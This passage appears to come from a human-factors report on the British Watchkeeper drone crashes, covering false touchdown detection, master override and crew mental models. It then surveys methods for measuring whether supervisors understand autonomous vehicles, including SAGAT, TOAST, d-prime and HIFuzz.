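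Instead, the software combines two measurements. Let *a* be the change in vertical acceleration from level flight, in metres per second squared, which is positive when something pushes the aircraft upwards. Let *q* be the rate at which the nose rises, in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose drops. While the touchdown window is open, the software registers a touchdown if

*a − q > 7*

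for a tenth of a second. The two quantities have different units, so the 7 has no physical meaning of its own. It is a threshold that should separate landings from flight.

In a real landing, the runway pushes the main wheels up and the nose then drops. If *a* is 2 and *q* is −6, the result is 8 and the software correctly registers a touchdown. If the aircraft instead pushes its nose down in mid-air at 12 degrees per second, *q* is −12 and *a* becomes negative. If *a* is −4, the result is again 8. These figures are invented, except for the 12 degrees per second, which one of the lost aircraft reached. The software can therefore register a touchdown in mid-air if the nose drops fast enough.

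The software also allows for a bounce. If the aircraft is accelerating downwards just after the first touch, the software registers an "air jump" and waits. Once *a* rises to about 1, it registers the aircraft as on the ground and does not check again. This works on a runway, where an aircraft touches, hops and settles, but one manoeuvre in the air can produce the same sequence when the nose drops, the aircraft sinks and the descent steadies.

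Two safeguards should prevent this. The window normally opens only when the aircraft is within a metre of the runway, and the software aborts the landing if the aircraft has not begun to roll freely within 2.8 seconds of the altimeter readings that open the window. Both safeguards failed or were absent in the accidents of 2014 and 2015, for different reasons.

### WK031, October 2014

The first of the three aircraft, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. A civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems was operating it, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240*, an entry in a user-editable database, lists the flight as training, although it took place under a permit for military flight tests. The Defence Safety Authority describes the company's flying at West Wales in that period as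 test flying.

The crew decided to end the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were forecast. FlightGlobal reports that they worried the laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway. A discrepancy in height would make the aircraft abort, so they selected the override for that condition and then master override.

Their worry was reasonable, but master override also had a less obvious effect. If the computer finds a fault in the laser altimeters after the under-run point while master override is on, it rejects both altimeters and opens the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. The designers chose the larger window because the aircraft then relies on a GPS height that may be wrong by several metres. But this also allows much more time in which a movement in flight could register as a landing. On WK031, the software registered a touchdown inside that window, and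 the aircraft pitched into the ground.

The crew had correctly predicted that the aircraft would abort if its altimeters disagreed, and they had good grounds for choosing an override. They also needed to know how the override would change the rest of the landing. A supervisor can easily lack that kind of knowledge, because the override works as its name suggests and its other effect appears only in the last seconds of flight.

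### WK006, November 2015

A year later the Army lost WK006 on a training flight at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The pilot and payload operator had finished their course less than three weeks before, and the captain was an instructor with 92 hours of live flying in Watchkeeper. Visibility was 150 metres when the aircraft took off just after 11 am on 2 November. The crew expected to bring it back through low cloud, and their reference cards contained a procedure for this.

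That procedure existed because cloud could make the laser altimeters give false readings. When an aircraft reached the connect point with cloud just below it, the laser light bounced back from the cloud and the altimeters could measure a height of less than a metre. This set off a false ground warning and aborted the landing, so crews were required to override the warning, as this crew did before their first approach. The same false reading also opened the touchdown window, which the procedure did not address.

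They made three approaches in twelve minutes. At the connect point the aircraft was each time more than 90 metres up.

| | First approach, 15:38 | Second approach, 15:42 | Third approach, 15:49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights from the two laser altimeters | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | 0.34 m and 0.94 m |
| What the software registered | An open window, no touchdown | A touchdown and a bounce | A touchdown, a bounce and a landing |
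| After 2.8 seconds | Automatic abort | Automatic abort | No abort, because of master override |
| Caution on the crew's screen | LAND STATUS TIMEOUT | LAND STATUS TIMEOUT | LAND STATUS TIMEOUT |
| What the crew did next | Repeated the landing command, then aborted by hand | Selected master override at 15:45 | Let the approach continue |

On the third approach the aircraft reached the connect point above its descent path and pitched nose-down to get onto it. Within four seconds, at a height of 99 metres, this manoeuvre caused the software to register a false touchdown. The error had no visible effect for almost a minute, because the aircraft still had to fly down the approach to the next stage, the semi-flare point at seven metres. There, because the software had already registered a touchdown, it skipped the flare and lowered the nose to press the nosewheel onto a runway that was still well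 below. The tail surfaces moved, and about a second and a half later the aircraft hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down.

Nobody could have saved the vehicle in the last second and a half. The supervisors could have intervened usefully only before then, and only if they had known what the caution meant.

### What the crew of WK006 believed

The clearest misreading came after the first abort and did no damage. The crew sent the landing command again to make sure the aircraft had received it, and expected the aircraft to resume the approach. Instead, it turned right, towards the first waypoint of the route home. Six seconds after repeating the command, the crew aborted manually, and the aircraft turned back towards its go-around point. Of the four kinds of misreading, this was a wrong prediction, and the flight data are enough to establish it.

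The wording of the caution may have contributed. In many computer systems, a timeout means that a message has gone unanswered, and repeating the command is a natural response. On Watchkeeper, it meant that the software had started to look for a touchdown and had not detected the aircraft rolling within 2.8 seconds. The same caution would have appeared if the aircraft had touched the runway and then failed to roll, so a crew could not tell from the wording whether the aircraft had touched down.

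A second clue was the message "Air jump", which appeared briefly on the screens of the pilot and payload operator. On the second approach this state lasted about a second and a half. It would have alarmed anyone who knew the landing logic, since an aircraft 90 metres up cannot bounce, but anyone else would have seen just another brief message during a busy approach.

The crew selected master override to stop the aircraft from aborting again. The touchdown timeout was one of the eight automatic aborts with no override of its own, so a crew that took it for another false alarm caused by cloud could suppress it only with master override. The crew was partly right, because false readings from cloud had caused both aborts. But the aborts also protected the aircraft, because the landing software had opened its touchdown window at the wrong height, and continuing the approach in this condition could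 end in a dive.

For most of the last approach, the crew's expectation was correct. The caution came up again, and the aircraft ignored it, as they had intended, and flew down towards the runway. If a test team had asked the crew every ten seconds what the aircraft would do next, nearly all their answers would have been scored as right.

Thales had recommended master override for when another go-around might increase the danger to people. The panel thought the crew selected it too early. WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours of it. The crew had more than three hours left on duty, and theirs was the only planned movement at the airfield, so the panel thought they would probably have got more time if they had asked for it. The captain nevertheless felt under pressure to land in the allotted half-hour. The crew also thought air traffic control was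 getting irritated with them, although the panel found no sign of irritation in the recordings.

The panel was right that the crew had time, but it is less obvious how they should have used it. They did not expect the weather to improve soon, and it improved only slightly, an hour after the crash. By then the sun had just set, and neither the crew nor the launch and recovery team was used to landing this aircraft in the dark. It would probably have been most useful to phone somebody who knew the software. Crews of other British military drones routinely got advice from their superiors and from industry before acting on an unusual problem, and the panel noted that this crew did not take the opportunity.

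The officer who had authorised the flight, a civilian employed by UAV Tactical Systems, was already with the crew in the control station. He had 435 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper, nearly five times as many as the captain, and unlike the engineer on a typical test day, he had authority over the flight. He discussed the problem with the crew but did not put on a headset, so he could not take a full part. According to the Defence Safety Authority (2016), he had also had no training for his role on Watchkeeper, which left him poorly prepared to stop the crew from selecting master override.

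### WK050, June 2018

WK050 crashed on 13 June 2018, again near West Wales Airport, but this time the software made the opposite mistake. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) reports that the aircraft landed beyond its planned touchdown point and the computer did not register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the aircraft automatically aborted the landing, increased power and climbed. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was 12 metres up. It glided across a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond the intended landing point. Nobody was hurt.

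Forces News reports that the aircraft was being tested. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018) lists 47th Regiment Royal Artillery as the operator and describes the flight only as military. The flight could have been a trial by an Army crew, but these accounts do not establish its purpose.

The ministry's investigators concluded that the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around", after which the crew could have ordered another approach. Forces News reports that this would have happened if the crew had taken control. This is almost certainly an error for "had not taken control", because an automatic go-around needs no pilot input and the pilot's intervention ended this one. The database entry also attributes the crash to a manual override during the go-around.

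The pilot's decision to cut the engine fits at least three beliefs. The pilot may have mistaken a healthy aircraft for a runaway, because it had just landed and was accelerating off the end of the runway without a command, and there was very little time to find out why. The pilot may instead have recognised the go-around but doubted that the aircraft would clear what lay ahead. Or the pilot may have had no idea what the aircraft was doing and preferred a crash nearby to one further away. In that last case the pilot did not misread the aircraft, and with a road and a school close to the airfield, cutting the engine was not foolish, although it turned out badly because the aircraft was working properly.

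The three accidents show why the touchdown threshold is hard to set. An aircraft can dive at the runway if the software registers a touchdown too easily, as WK031 and WK006 did, but it can take off again after landing if the software misses the touchdown. After WK006, the panel recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown in the air. Any such change may have made missed touchdowns more likely, though this is a guess. A test team that corrects one of these errors should test for the other and tell its supervisors about it, because someone who has learned to fear a dive on landing will not expect the aircraft to take off without an order.

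### Two aircraft lost in Cardigan Bay

Two more Watchkeepers crashed into the sea off West Wales in early 2017. The landing software was not a factor in either crash, and it is harder to tell what part misreading the aircraft's behaviour played.

The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* records that a crew from Thales and UAV Tactical Systems was testing the de-icing on the unmanned aircraft WK042 on 3 February, and that the official inquiry found a false airspeed reading and a stall. If an aircraft's computer works from a false airspeed, the screens in the control station will normally show the same figure. A supervisor who believes that figure will misjudge the aircraft's speed despite reading the display correctly. Better knowledge of the automation would help such a supervisor only if it included another way to estimate the speed.

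WK043 was lost on 24 March, on a flight to train Army students. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200763* describes a mixed crew from the Army and the companies, flying under a permit for military flight tests. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* reports that the engine speed began to fluctuate almost at once. The pilots headed out to sea, followed their emergency procedures and received a series of error messages. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes into the flight. Investigators blamed a computer failure, with inadequate training as a contributing cause.

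The error messages resemble the series of small faults that Celi and colleagues described on a submersible. Students on a conversion course are especially unlikely to work out which fault came first when they are only minutes past take-off and the engine might stop.

WK031, WK043 and perhaps WK050 also show how loosely the label "test" is used. Company crews and Army students can both train under a test permit. The permit means that the aircraft is not yet fully proven, but there may be nobody in the control station who knows the software as a developer would.

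### What the organisations knew

It would be unfair to ask why the crew of WK006 did not understand the landing logic without asking who did.

The panel had to request a detailed description of the software, and was then allowed to read Elbit's specification under the supervision of UAV Tactical Systems and Thales. It listed limited British understanding of the technical issues in recovering the aircraft as a factor that made the accident more likely. It recommended that the ministry obtain a full description of the flight control system and the computer's logic, and include it in the aircraft's documents in enough detail to help crews in an emergency. The crew evidently had no such description, and the panel found that the technical manual contained too little about the landing.

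More worryingly, the panel also asked for a thorough review to find every circumstance in which the software could register a touchdown in the air. By then, in 2016, two aircraft had crashed because of false touchdowns, and probably nobody had a complete list of the circumstances that could cause them.

Thales and Elbit had designed the system and knew how each rule worked, and they knew that cloud could produce false altimeter readings. They seem to have missed how the rules combined. Each rule has a sensible purpose. One switches the altimeters on early to test them, one opens the window at a low height, one allows for a bounce, and one lets the crew suppress a false alarm. The altimeters could measure reliably up to 30 metres according to the technical manual, or 50 according to their manufacturer. At the connect point, the aircraft was about 110 metres up, so a valid reading there could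 hardly have come from the ground, but the software did not compare it with the height from GPS or air pressure. An engineer could check all these rules one at a time and still miss the accident. Rushby's model checking searches for this sort of combination, but it would have found this one only if somebody had thought to include an altimeter that measures the distance to a cloud.

Existing knowledge did not always reach the people responsible for the aircraft. Nobody told the ministry official responsible for Watchkeeper's airworthiness about a weather restriction at West Wales Airport, where the companies flew. Documents and training material still described Watchkeeper as an all-weather system. In the Army, none of the people in 11 supervisory and safety posts was qualified on the aircraft. The officer in charge of the battery's flying was new to the job and also unqualified on it, so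 he had to rely on the captain and the authorising officer, and he first heard of the trouble when the aircraft crashed.

The Army stopped flying Watchkeeper between the two accidents and resumed in March 2015. The ministry's project team had no active independent safety adviser from the end of January until May that year, but the panel did not think this had contributed to the crash. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) did not appear until August 2016, nine months after WK006 was lost, although the Army had received safety advice in the meantime.

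The word "misreading" fits only if a supervisor had some chance of reading the aircraft's reasons. The crew of WK006 had a caution that could mean several things, a manual with little about the landing and a procedure that treated cloud as a nuisance. Their mental model was wrong, but it matched what their organisation had told them.

### Separating misreading from the other causes

The panel on WK006 named three causes: cloud at the connect point, the use of the laser altimeters there, and flawed software logic. It also named 11 contributory factors. Sorted by kind, the 14 look like this:

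| Kind of factor | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, software and flight path | 4 | False altimeter heights; a touchdown registered in the air |
| Information and procedures | 5 | No limits on cloud for landing; routine use of the low-cloud procedure |
| Training | 1 | No specific training for the authorising officer |
| Crew decisions | 4 | Repeated attempts to land in cloud; master override |

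The grouping is debatable. Limited British understanding, for instance, counts here as missing information but could equally go under training. None of the 14 is that the crew misread the aircraft. The panel described what the crew decided and what they lacked, so a reader has to infer what the crew believed from the commands they sent, the voice recordings and what they told the panel later.

The inference is stronger for some of the five accidents than for others:

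| Aircraft | Kind of flight | Technical failure | What the crew did | Evidence of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | Company crew under a test permit; listed as training | Laser altimeters, then touchdown detection | Selected master override | Foresaw the abort correctly; may not have known about the 20-metre window |
| WK006 | Army training | Laser altimeters in cloud, then touchdown detection | Repeated the landing command; later selected master override | Clear for the repeated command; probable for the aborts |
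| WK042 | Company trial of de-icing | Airspeed | Not a main issue in these accounts | Weak, because the data were false |
| WK043 | Army training under a test permit | Engine speed and computer | Headed out to sea and followed emergency procedures | Not established |
| WK050 | Described as a test; Army operator | Touchdown detection | Cut the engine during a go-around | Plausible, but other beliefs fit |

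Every one of these accidents involved a technical failure, but the crews' understanding also mattered. Without master override, WK006 would have aborted its third approach as it had the first two, and the crew would still have had an aircraft with hours of fuel. However, even a supervisor who knew everything about the landing logic would have been compensating for a design fault. If a test team had responded to the crash only by training people to interpret LAND STATUS TIMEOUT, the fault would have remained and could have led to another crash when a crew forgot the training.

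Operators who are following procedure can also look as if they have misread the vehicle. The crew overrode the ground warning on their first approach because the reference cards told them to, but someone who knew only that they overrode it might conclude that they had misjudged the aircraft. The panel made this distinction, counting the routine use of the low-cloud procedure as a contributory factor and separately criticising the crew for later departing from the cards without enough reason.

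### Hindsight

The WK006 panel called the crew's choice of master override premature, but it judged that choice with hindsight. The crew made it two minutes and 43 seconds after the second abort. The panel worked for nearly nine months with help from a psychologist, accident investigators, the companies involved and the manufacturer's specification, and it could trace the consequences of the choice to a twentieth of a second. Anyone who reads the timeline also has the benefit of hindsight, because they already know which message mattered.

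The panel separated cause from fault more carefully than many accident investigators do. It defined a contributory factor as one that made the accident more likely, whether or not anybody was at fault. Under that definition, it counted the decision to fly with low cloud in the forecast as a contributory factor but still judged the launch reasonable, since no rule forbade it and the students needed the flight.

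The crew's memories have the same problem. The panel could check them against voice recordings of the recovery and the crash, though several other recordings it expected to find were missing or damaged. It could not replay the screens because the control station had no replay function. It is therefore possible to establish that the "air jump" message appeared, but much harder to establish whether anyone was looking at that part of the screen. A crew member who has since learned what the message means may honestly remember finding it odd, even if they did not at the time.

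Outsiders have even less information about WK050. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its investigation in response to a freedom of information request, it withheld some passages to protect personal data, relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. The commercial passages covered technical details of the contractor's system and processes, which readers may need to tell a misreading from a fault. The ministry may well have had good reasons, but other test teams cannot learn from any landing rule that was withheld.

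### The landings that nobody investigated

By 2019, five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers had been wrecked in crashes. These crashes do not show how often crews misread the aircraft, and measuring that is not an accident investigator's job. Under the order that set up the inquiry into WK042, reproduced by the Defence Safety Authority (2019), the panel's task was to investigate the circumstances and recommend how to prevent a recurrence. That task did not include counting the flights on which a supervisor saw a strange turn, worked out the reason and rightly left the aircraft alone.

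Investigators cannot work out from accident files alone how often supervisors misread a vehicle's behaviour. Suppose two fleets each have 200 automatic aborts in a year. Supervisors misread 20 of them in the first fleet and 100 in the second, but four of the misread aborts end in a crash in each fleet, because the second fleet's design makes a crash after a misreading less likely. Each fleet also has two crashes after aborts that the supervisors understood, so both have files on six crashes, four of which followed a misreading.

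| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic aborts | 200 | 200 |
| Aborts misread | 20 | 100 |
| Crashes after a misreading | 4 | 4 |
| Crashes after a correct reading | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crashes that involved a misreading | 67% | 67% |
| Share of aborts misread | 10% | 50% |

An investigator who saw only the crashes could not tell the fleets apart, and would overestimate the rate of misreading in both.

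Interventions distort the record further. WK050 became an accident because the pilot cut the engine on an aircraft that would have recovered. If a pilot cuts the engine on an aircraft that is about to hit a house, there will also be a wreck, and investigators will have to work out what it would have hit. If a supervisor stops a boat that would have been fine, there is usually no wreck or investigation, only a log entry.

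The repeated landing command on WK006 would also have gone unrecorded if the cloud had lifted for the next attempt. The crew would have landed and perhaps mentioned an odd right turn at their debrief. The inquiry recorded their wrong prediction only because the aircraft crashed twelve minutes later for another reason.

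## How to measure whether a supervisor understood the vehicle

To estimate how often supervisors misread a vehicle, a test team has to record what the supervisors believe during ordinary runs, before anyone knows the outcome, and then compare those beliefs with the logs. Researchers have several methods for this, but most come from simulators and work less well on a real vehicle, which nobody can pause.

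### Freezing the run

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for flight simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. In a test of an unmanned boat, the experimenter might ask which mode the boat is in, why it last changed course and where it will be in a minute. The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records.

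Participants cannot easily prepare, because the freezes come at random and the questions cover many things. However, they have to answer from memory, so a supervisor who has forgotten the boat's speed but could find it on the screen in half a second will get that question wrong, even though they may be supervising well.

A test team cannot freeze a real boat. It can order a small drone to hover or a ground vehicle to stop, but that order changes the mode the supervisor would be asked about. Blanking the screens while a vehicle is moving also removes a safeguard, so a second supervisor would have to watch the vehicle in the meantime. A safer compromise is to play recorded data from a live run to other supervisors later and freeze the playback. This would show what a person could have understood from those screens, but not what the supervisor on duty did understand.

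### Asking while the vehicle moves

Evaluators can also ask questions during the run and leave the screens on. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the evaluator first asks whether the supervisor is ready for a question. A long wait before the supervisor says yes suggests that they are busy, and a long wait before they answer the question suggests that they had to search for the answer.

An evaluator who asks "What is it avoiding?" reveals that the boat is avoiding something. It is better to ask "What is it doing, and why?" every time, including when the boat is simply following its route. The evaluator also has to stop asking questions when a run becomes dangerous, which is when the supervisor's understanding is of most interest. Most answers will therefore come from calm periods, and the average will probably overstate how well the supervisor understood the boat.

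Predictions are easier to score than explanations, because the evaluator can soon compare them with what the vehicle does. The evaluator might ask what the boat will do in the next minute and how sure the supervisor is. If a supervisor makes 50 predictions with 80% confidence, about 40 should come true. But a vehicle usually continues what it is already doing, so a correct prediction can show little about the supervisor's understanding. The Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down would have predicted nearly all of their last approach correctly. The best time to ask is shortly before the automation has to choose what to do, such as when another vessel comes near or the team is about to cut the link.

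Predicting when automation will fail is harder than knowing how often it fails. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports an experiment that illustrates this. In it, 98 Australian undergraduates identified ships through a simulated periscope with advice from an automated assistant. The assistant was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Participants could not have known which advice to reject from the overall figure alone; they had to notice the effect of fog. Carter and colleagues accordingly define trust as a person's confidence in their own ability to predict the automation's errors. This definition is unusual, but it suits test teams because they can check the predictions.

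If a supervisor intervenes, the evaluator cannot check the supervisor's prediction of what the vehicle would have done. Even a correct prediction can rest on a wrong reason, as in the example of the boat and the wake. The evaluator should therefore also ask for the reason behind the prediction, at least sometimes.

### Replaying the run afterwards

In a replay interview, the supervisor watches a recording of the screens after the run. The evaluator pauses it and asks what the supervisor was thinking at that point. This doesn't disturb the run and leaves time for a long answer, but the supervisor now knows how the run turned out.

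A team can reduce this problem by interviewing the supervisor before the debrief and before anyone has opened the logs, and by pausing the recording before each outcome appears. The supervisor may still make up a plausible reason during the interview, so replay works best for expanding on something they said during the run. For example, if the supervisor said "it's going round something" at 10:41, the interviewer can ask what they thought the vehicle was avoiding.

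The team also has to prepare for the interview by setting up a screen recorder and a shared clock, because some control stations, such as Watchkeeper's, have no replay function. This equipment costs little compared with another week at a test range.

### Comparing interventions with the log

The log records the time of every intervention, so evaluators can study interventions without questioning anyone. Suppose an unmanned boat's software records a steering fault at 14:02:10. The alarm reaches the control station at 14:02:14, the supervisor presses stop at 14:02:31 and the boat receives the command at 14:02:33. The whole sequence takes 23 seconds, but only 17 of them pass between the alarm and the supervisor's response. The supervisor may have spent that time noticing the alarm, working out what it meant or asking the engineer about it. A short response time does not show that the supervisor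 understood the vehicle, because someone who pressed stop at every alarm without thinking would respond much faster.

The absence of an intervention is even harder to interpret. When a boat makes an odd but harmless turn and the supervisor leaves it alone, the evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the supervisor understood the turn or was looking at another screen. Even when a supervisor does intervene, the reason may be only haste or a bad mood, as in Brisbane.

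Counting interventions is not enough to tell whether a supervisor understood the vehicle. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which performance first rose and then fell as teammates intervened more in each other's work. By that account, a run with no interventions might have gone very well, or nobody might have been paying attention. The intervention log is most useful for choosing which moments to ask the supervisor about.

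### Questionnaires about trust and workload

Test teams like questionnaires because they take a few minutes and produce a number. Defence testers use one called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), created by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. Four of its nine items concern how well people understand the system, and the other five concern how well it performs.

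A questionnaire score for understanding measures only how well supervisors think they understand the vehicle. In *Understanding Is Key*, railway signallers who worked with ARS, software that sets routes for trains, rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I can predict what ARS will do from moment to moment". A signaller who strongly agrees may be right, but to find out, somebody would have to collect the signaller's predictions and compare them with what ARS did. In the tunnel simulator, the novices were slightly more confident than the experienced participants but gave worse help.

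TOAST's developers tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples, and its scores predicted people's scores on measures of related ideas. This suggests that TOAST measures trust about as well as similar questionnaires do. These results do not show that people with high scores understand the automation, or even that they use it more.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores match what people do. They asked 294 people recruited online to sort pictures of live bullets from pictures of empty casings, with an automated helper that could do the sorting for them. The helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. An introductory text gave some participants a better understanding of the helper than it gave others. Participants filled in TOAST before training, after a series of single decisions,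 and after a series in which they either handed four pictures at a time to the helper or sorted them by hand.

People settled into a stable pattern of using the helper after about 15 decisions. In the later series, the size of the penalty for a mistake explained most of the variation in how many people chose to do the work themselves. TOAST scores at the end of the experiment did not correlate with how much each person relied on the helper. Porter and Fealing still recommend using TOAST widely to predict how people will accept new systems, though their result hardly supports this.

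The questionnaire may still be useful despite this result, because the participants earned a dollar or two, no vehicle was involved, and people rely on automation for reasons other than trust. Porter and Fealing point out that someone may let a machine do a job because the job is boring. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes a theory that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Under that theory, a supervisor who had little trust in the boat but even less in their own steering would leave the boat in control.

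Questionnaires may be better at comparing displays than at judging individuals. In the periscope experiment, the assistant's voice rose at the end of a phrase when its advice was wrong and fell when it was right. Participants who heard this signal trusted the assistant more and used its advice more accurately than those who heard a flat voice or random changes of tone. A group's average trust and accuracy can rise together even when one person's high trust score is weak evidence about that person.

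Workload ratings measure understanding even less directly. In the most common one, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. None of the six ratings is about what the vehicle was doing, so a supervisor who missed three mode changes may honestly report a low workload. The ratings are still worth collecting, because a supervisor who understands the vehicle only with great effort may not be able to keep that up for a ten-hour run.

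### Telling a fault from a strange design

A supervisor might be good at spotting faults only because they suspect everything. To rule this out, an evaluator also has to show the supervisor some behaviour that looks odd but is what the designers intended.

Suppose a supervisor judges 60 events, of which 20 are real faults and 40 are unusual but designed behaviours. The supervisor calls 16 of the faults faults and wrongly calls 12 of the designed behaviours faults. The hit rate is 16/20 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 12/40 = 0.30. The formula for *d′* is the one from the experiments on accepting plans, except that a hit is now a fault that the supervisor recognises:

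*d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37*

*d′* is based on a model in which each event gives the supervisor an impression of how wrong the vehicle looks. The impressions from designed behaviours form a bell curve, and those from faults form another, further up the scale. If the curves have the same width, *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. At 0, the two kinds of event look alike to the supervisor. At 1.37, a supervisor who saw one fault and one designed behaviour side by side would pick out the fault about 83% of the time.

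How much suspicion it takes before the supervisor says "fault" is a separate matter, and accuracy mixes the two together:

| Supervisor | Faults called faults, of 20 | Designed behaviours called faults, of 40 | Correct answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 16 | 12 | 73% | 1.37 |
| A more suspicious one | 19 | 24 | 58% | 1.39 |
| One who never reports a fault | 0 | 0 | 67% | None can be calculated |

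The suspicious supervisor distinguishes faults from designed behaviour as well as the first supervisor does, but has much lower accuracy. This supervisor needs a different rule for when to report a fault, and more training on the automation might not help. The third supervisor gets two thirds of the answers right despite having learned nothing.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of events that are faults. Suppose the next set contains 10 faults and 90 designed behaviours, and the first supervisor's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. That supervisor will be right 71 times out of 100, while the one who never reports a fault will be right 90 times. When the vehicle works most of the time, a supervisor can therefore score high accuracy by assuming that it always works.

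Even *d′* does not measure whether a supervisor identified the right cause. A supervisor may correctly report a fault but blame the rudder when the compass had failed. Estimating *d′* precisely also takes more events than most test campaigns supply. With 60 events, the 95% confidence interval around a *d′* of 1.37 runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, or from weak to very good discrimination. The 12 missions in Brisbane produced five safety events. Even if all five had been faults, collecting 20 faults at that rate would have taken 48 missions, and the software would probably have changed in that time.

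With very few events, a single answer can change the conclusion about a supervisor's understanding. In a campaign with five faults and ten designed behaviours, for example, a supervisor might recognise all five faults and raise three false alarms. The formula for *d′* has no finite value at a hit rate of 1, so evaluators usually add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faults and designed behaviours. This gives a *d′* of 1.86. If the supervisor had missed one fault, *d′* would have been 1.15.

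### HIFuzz and the search for odd behaviour

One way to get more events is to produce them on purpose. Software testers have long used fuzz testing, in which a program feeds another program many altered inputs to see what breaks. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to how people operate small drones, varying which switch they move, how far and when.

In the spring of 2023, a drone belonging to Chambers and colleagues crossed its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot, who was only supervising, had not told the drone what to do at the boundary and had left the throttle slightly above neutral, then lost track of where the drone was going and did not act in time. Chambers and colleagues thought it short-sighted to blame the pilot, and looked for the points at which their design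 turned ordinary slips into accidents.

HIFuzz works through three levels, from cheap and safe to expensive and real:

| Level | Who acts | Vehicle | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software in place of a pilot | Simulated | 700 | Nine groups of similar outcomes, from which the researchers picked 29 tests |
| 2 | Two of the researchers | Simulated, with a real handheld controller | 29 | 19 problematic, 10 acceptable |
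| 3 | A human pilot | Real | 1 | Confirmed that a repair worked |

At the first level, the software varied the drone's mode, the stage of the flight, the throttle position, the wind, the geofence settings and the exact timing of each action. Even without counting timing, there were about 160,000 possible combinations, so 700 runs covered less than half a percent of them. The researchers marked a run as abnormal if the drone flew too high or for too long, landed too fast or did not finish its mission. These checks could show that an action was dangerous, but the researchers had to imagine how a person would have interpreted it.

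At the second level, a phone app gave the person acting as pilot instructions on what to do and when. In one run, the pilot switched modes during a climb as instructed, and the drone kept going until it was 377 metres up and more than 550 metres away. Three other runs tested the switch that stops the motors. In one, the drone landed immediately, as it should have. In another it flew home, and in the third the automation counteracted the pilot's inputs until the drone crashed.

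Four reviewers sorted the problems into eight types. In one type, the drone changed mode by itself without notifying anyone, and the pilot was unaware of the change and did not understand how the drone was flying. The invented boat example involved the same kind of unnoticed change. Three other types involved a loss of awareness around a mode change, such as a pilot choosing a mode that did not suit that stage of the flight. A program standing in for a pilot cannot lose awareness, so the first level alone would not have revealed these problems.

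The researchers took the throttle problem through the whole process. The drone's motors would start only with the throttle fully down, but the throttle had to be in neutral in case the pilot needed to take over. So pilots had to move it during take-off, often while watching several drones. They almost always remembered, but they frequently left it slightly off neutral. The researchers reprogrammed the take-off so that the throttle could stay in neutral throughout, and added a warning for when it was not. The fix worked in the one field test.

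HIFuzz is good at finding situations that a supervisor could misread, but it does not measure how often supervisors misread them. The two testers belonged to the team that built the drones, and they followed the app's instructions on what to press. The app shows questions about situation awareness after each run, but Chambers and colleagues left a study of pilots' answers for later. The selection also favoured strange outcomes, so 19 problems in 29 runs is not an estimate of how often problems occur on ordinary flights.

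A test team could still use the method to build a collection of events for the *d′* exercise and show them to supervisors who had no part in making them. The team would first have to settle the correct answers. The four reviewers, who had built the drones, initially agreed on only 17 of the 29 runs and had to discuss the other 12. A supervisor who gives the "wrong" answer in ten seconds on a run like those 12 may not have misread anything. The collection would also lack faults that occur only outdoors, such as one that affected the developers' drones for several months, appearing in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator.

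### What the guidance recommends and who has checked it

The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, describes tests of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. But calibrated trust is hard to test early in a campaign because nobody yet knows how reliable the vehicle is.

IDA's framework is more specific about what to measure. Wojton and colleagues divide the measures into capability (what the team of people and machines can do when the test begins), interaction (how they work together during it) and performance (what they achieve). Mission results alone are not enough to identify where the team is vulnerable. In their example, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. The survivors may all reach the medic even though the medic has misunderstood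 how the drone chooses where to search, and that misunderstanding might matter in the next building.

The list for the human member includes the mental model, situation awareness, trust, attention, workload and reliance. Wojton and colleagues want measures to be relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective. They name standard questionnaires for workload and usability. They also define mental models, but they give no instrument for measuring them and say that testers can estimate them only imperfectly. This leaves the test team without a ready-made measure of the supervisor's mental model, which is what it most needs to know.

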